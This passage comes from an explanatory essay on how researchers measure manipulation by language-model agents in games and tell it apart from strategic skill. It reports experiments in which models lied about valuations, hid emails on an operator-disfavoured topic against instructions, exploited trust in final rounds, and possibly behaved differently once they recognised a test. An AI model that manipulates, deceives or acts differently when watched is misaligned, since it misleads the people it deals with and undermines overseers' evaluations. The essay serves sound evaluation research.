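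The proposal depends heavily on listing the right properties. Tilli acknowledges that a missing or badly defined property could make earlier work obsolete. Properties may also not combine as expected, as with the models that predicted an opponent correctly but still chose the wrong move. A 2026 version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only when agents interact. Describing manipulation requires these properties, because whether it succeeds depends on the target as well as the manipulator.

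### Defecting is not manipulating

In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time and can't talk. A player who defects hasn't misreported anything or misled anyone, and can't influence what the other player learns. Defection is the best response, and Tewolde and colleagues had told the models to maximise their own points.

The same models often cooperated when cooperation could serve their own interests. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), they averaged 0.07 in the plain games. The average rose to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, 0.70 when they could delegate their choice to a mediator, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts to pay one another. Showing players their partners' past behaviour helped much less (0.23 to 0.32). In their reasoning, the models mostly justified their choices by self-interest.

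Cooperation isn't proof of good behaviour either. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents can cooperate at the expense of others, as the price-fixing sellers did.

Cooperation also has no consistent relationship with model strength. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament of about 10,000 repeated games between more than 100 models, in which larger models defected less than smaller ones in the same series. In CoopEval's single-round games, recent models defected whether they were large or small, and the weakest of the six models cooperated most.

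These results don't necessarily conflict. A player in a repeated game may cooperate to avoid retaliation, so a larger model might defect less because it plans better. One tournament model, GLM-4.5, finished in the top 15 while mostly cooperating, and often persuaded its opponents to agree to a draw. A count of defections would not measure its influence on other players, whether or not that influence was honest.

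*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found a similar mixture of trends among 25 models playing 38 games. The models scored fairly similarly on coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Comparison | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku models (small) | 39–40% |
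| Claude Sonnet and Opus models (larger) | 69–72% |
| GPT-4o Mini, then GPT-5 Nano (newer) | 50.3%, then 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Gemini 3 Flash (newer) | 8.3%, then 56.8% |

Larger Claude models cooperated more. Cooperation also changed in newer generations of OpenAI and Google models, but in opposite directions. These results don't show whether any of the models became better at manipulation.

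The last round of a repeated game is harder to interpret. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Affonso describes this as building trust and then exploiting it. It would be manipulation if Gemini cooperated early to lull its partner, but a player that cooperated only while its partner could retaliate would behave the same way. The partner also knew which round was last. A plan to defect in the last round, found in Gemini's reasoning from early rounds, would be better evidence of manipulation.

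### Six tasks and no common ranking

If manipulation were a single trait, the models that manipulate most in one task should also manipulate most in others. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding tested this in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (June 2026) with six models and 13,590 scenarios. They varied the incentive, the difficulty of the task, and the instructions, which ranged from banning manipulation to explicitly permitting it.

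| Task | What counted as manipulation | What affected it most |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over 100 tokens | Overstating one's valuation by more than 10% | Incentive |
| Contributing to a village fund | Keeping tokens back | Instructions |
| Sorting a user's emails | Hiding messages on a topic the operator dislikes | Instructions |
| Arguing for a false claim | Moving jurors towards it | Difficulty (what the jurors already believed) |
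| Selling a product | False or misleading answers to a buyer | Difficulty (how bad the product was) |
| Rating candidates on a committee | Inflating the rating of a secretly favoured candidate | Difficulty (how weak that candidate was) |

The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, the paper lists the identifiers for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as "gpt-5" and "deepseek-v3.2", so these two may have been older models than their labels suggest.

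Zaman and colleagues ranked the models on each task by how much they manipulated when the instructions permitted it, then compared the rankings for every pair of tasks except those involving email. The average rank correlation was 0.055, on a scale where 1 means that two tasks put the models in the same order and −1 means that the order is reversed. For example, one model ranked first for manipulation in the debate and last in sales.

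The researchers divide the tasks into two groups. In the bargaining, village and email tasks, they classify manipulation as misrepresenting future actions, and it depended mainly on instructions and incentives. They had predicted that the email task would fit this pattern, and it did, with instructions having about six times as much effect as difficulty. In the other tasks, manipulation meant distorting facts, and difficulty mattered most.

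That prediction supports the division fairly well, but six tasks are very few. Zaman and colleagues ran a test that accounted for the small number, using the first five tasks and the email task's planned grouping. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.106, which is not significant by the usual standard. The grouping is also debatable, since an agent that overstates how much it values something is misrepresenting a fact.

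Bargaining shows why low rates of lying are hard to interpret. Each agent states a valuation and receives a share of the tokens proportional to it. If the true values are 1 and 80, the first agent gets 1.2 tokens when both are honest, but 50 if it claims 80. Claude lied in 11.9% of cases overall and Llama in 9.5%, the lowest rates of the six models.

Claude lied less as the penalty for lying increased, while Llama's rate of lying hardly changed, even when the penalty was much larger than the possible gain. Zaman and colleagues conclude that Llama wasn't weighing the penalty against the gain, and that its low rate of lying was not a sign of general honesty. The email task supports this. Claude hid no messages in nearly every condition, while Llama mishandled messages on the disliked topic about 20 percentage points more often than other messages, even when its instructions forbade this.

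### One ability or one tendency

Zaman and colleagues conclude that manipulation isn't a stable trait of a model, but six models are a small sample for this. With so few, the rank correlation between two tasks would have to be about 0.89 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and none of the pairs comes close. The average over ten pairs is more informative. A strong common ranking would probably have shown up in the average, but a weak one could easily have gone unnoticed.

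The debate task also lowers the average a lot. Of the ten correlations on Zaman and colleagues' conference poster, the four that involve the debate average −0.25 and the other six average 0.26. There may be some shared tendency across the remaining tasks, although the 0.26 average is also very uncertain with so few models.

The debate should be treated differently because it measured whether the model changed the jurors' beliefs after the experimenters had assigned it the false side. The other tasks mostly measured what the model chose to do. Claiming a higher valuation or keeping tokens back takes no great skill. Keeping tokens back also doesn't mislead anyone unless the model had promised to contribute, so without such a promise it is closer to defection than to manipulation.

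The low average is therefore decent evidence against a single strong propensity to manipulate, but only weak evidence about ability. Models might all become better at manipulation as they become more capable, yet differ in when they use it. Even the debate is a poor test of ability, because the jurors' starting beliefs affected the results more than anything else the experiment varied.

To test ability, an experimenter would tell every model to manipulate as well as it could in each task, then compare each model's gain with the largest gain possible. If the models ranked similarly across tasks, that would suggest a common ability. The experiment should include tasks where the manipulation is hard to compute, since almost any model can manipulate when it only has to state a larger number.

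A model's tendency to manipulate can also be an unreliable guide to its ability to do so. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro in conversations about public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successfully it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Counting tactics, as CogManip also does, is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect.

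### Measuring skill in unfamiliar games

To separate skill from manipulation, researchers need a good measure of skill. Famous games are a poor choice because a model may have memorized how to play them. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a program that generates new two-player card games.

One of these games uses eight cards. Between rounds of betting, a player can peek at an opponent's card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. At the end, a pair of jacks adds 3 points and each king subtracts 3. A model gets the rules and plays a single deal, with no chat and no memory of earlier deals.

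Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games. Nine played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September. GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated strength, at 0.72 chips per game above the average, while Llama 3.3 70B was 2.56 below it. The top few models were too close to rank reliably.

Shadarevian and colleagues could compute perfect play for 27 of the games. Five leading models broke even against it, while the three weakest lost about 0.88 chips per deal. The most complicated games were too large to solve, so the leading models may still have weaknesses there.

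The ranking also predicted how well ten of the models did in six new games, including a market and a negotiation. After the researchers controlled for the models' Arena ratings, the rank correlation was still 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 1.00. GENSTRAT therefore seems to measure strategic skill that a general ability rating does not.

It comes close to measuring skill without manipulation, because a model can't make false promises in chat or train its opponent over many deals. The model can still bluff, so the separation isn't complete.

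Another experiment separated knowing an opponent's strategy from using that knowledge. The models played against programs, and in some matches the rules included the program's full strategy. On a scale where 1 is the best possible response and 0 the worst, GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with this information and 0.81 without it. The excess over 1 is within the margin of error. Llama scored 0.53 in both cases, so missing information wasn't the main reason for its low score.

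### Separating the gain from the skill

The most direct test is to have the same model play the game twice, once under a rule that allows only honest play and once without that rule. The invented figures below illustrate this for a game where the best honest play earns 50 points and the best play of any kind earns 80.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score when held to honesty | 48 | 30 |
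| Score when free | 65 | 50 |
| Skill (honest score divided by 50) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Gain from manipulation | 17 | 20 |

B gains more points by manipulating than A does, even though A beats B under both rules. Most of A's score comes from honest skill, so someone who looked only at the free games might mistake A for the better manipulator.

B also had more room to improve (up to 50 points, compared with 32 for A), so A achieved a larger share of its possible gain (53%, compared with 40% for B). Researchers should publish both scores for each model, because a single index would hide this difference.

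It can be difficult to hold a model to honest play. An instruction may not be enough, as Llama's behaviour in the email task shows. In bargaining, a program could compare each stated valuation with the true one and reject any lie. Enforcing honesty is much harder in conversation, because a speaker can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention.

Akbulut and colleagues varied the instructions they gave Gemini. In one condition, they told it to use manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden goal. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. Some participants read information cards instead of talking to a model. Comparing the first two conditions gives an idea of what manipulative tactics add to ordinary persuasion, although a model with a hidden goal is not fully honest even if everything it says is true.

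Manipulative tactics also have to be compared with effective honest ones. In their *Diplomacy* experiment on persuasion, Duffy and colleagues told models to use one tactic at a time on an unfriendly Mistral Small. Lies worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness, but so did apologies that the prompt called sincere. Comparing lies only with reasoned argument would exaggerate the advantage of lying. The apologies may not have been sincere, though, because the models were instructed to make them.

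Removing the message channel is simpler, and Duffy and colleagues did this to find that o3's lead over Kimi K2 didn't depend on talk. But it also prevents honest players from coordinating, so the change in score measures the effect of all communication, both honest and manipulative. Replacing free conversation with accurate announcements of planned moves would preserve some of the honest communication.

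An experimenter can also replace the target with one that can't be manipulated, such as a program that knows both true valuations in bargaining, or a strategyproof rule in voting. An agent that misreports just as often under the strategyproof rule isn't responding to an opportunity to manipulate, so the false manipulation rate is useful alongside the discovery rate.

For steering, the replacement could be an opponent that never learns, such as a program that always plays Left. In the first payoff table, playing Down benefits the agent only because the learner eventually switches to Right, so the agent has no reason to play it against this program. An agent that plays Down only against the learner is probably steering it, while one that plays Down against both opponents is probably just playing badly.

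Researchers who compare many models could instead control statistically for skill, using a measure such as GENSTRAT. This would identify models that gain more from manipulation than their skill predicts. It wouldn't show whether stronger models are more dangerous, because planning ability is part of what makes a manipulator effective, and controlling for it could hide a real danger.

### When good play requires bluffing

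One objection to all of these tests is that some games, such as poker, have no clear boundary between manipulation and skill. Suppose there are 2 chips in the pot and a player has the winning hand half the time. She can bet 2 more, and her opponent must then call or fold.

If she bets only with winning hands, an opponent who knows this will always fold, so she wins the pot half the time and earns 1 chip on average. If she also bets with half of her losing hands, one bet in three is a bluff. An opponent who calls wins 4 chips a third of the time and loses 2 the rest of the time, so calling gains him nothing on average. She earns 1.5 chips on average whether he calls or folds.

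The extra half chip comes entirely from bluffing, so the calculation from the previous example still works. But it is odd to call the lower figure the player's skill. A poker player who never bluffs plays worse and is hardly more honest, because betting isn't a claim about her cards. Similarly, a ban on betrayal would make *So Long Sucker* impossible to win.

The objection holds for bluffing games, but not for all games. A false valuation in a negotiation is easy to identify, and so is a ballot that differs from the voter's true ranking. Researchers who want to separate manipulation from skill should mainly use games like these. If they also use bluffing games, they can report the gain from bluffing separately and let readers decide whether to call it manipulation or skill.

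### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Tilli cites several studies that found this, and considers the risk especially high in simulations that look nothing like agents' normal work. Zaman and colleagues didn't measure whether their models recognised the tests. An invented card game with a rulebook still looks like a test even if the model has never seen it, so using new games doesn't solve the problem.

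This could distort the comparison between honest and free play. If Model A avoided manipulation because it suspected a test, it might score 48 under both rules, as a skilled and honest player would. The bias could also go the other way, since a model might bluff freely in a game because it knows there are no real victims, but be honest with a real customer.

Tilli suggests that small tasks aimed at one property may be easier to disguise than whole simulated dilemmas. An experimenter could give a model the same negotiation twice, once labelled as a benchmark and once placed among ordinary office tasks, and compare how much it gains from manipulation in each. A large difference would show that the label matters, but a small one would be harder to interpret because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.
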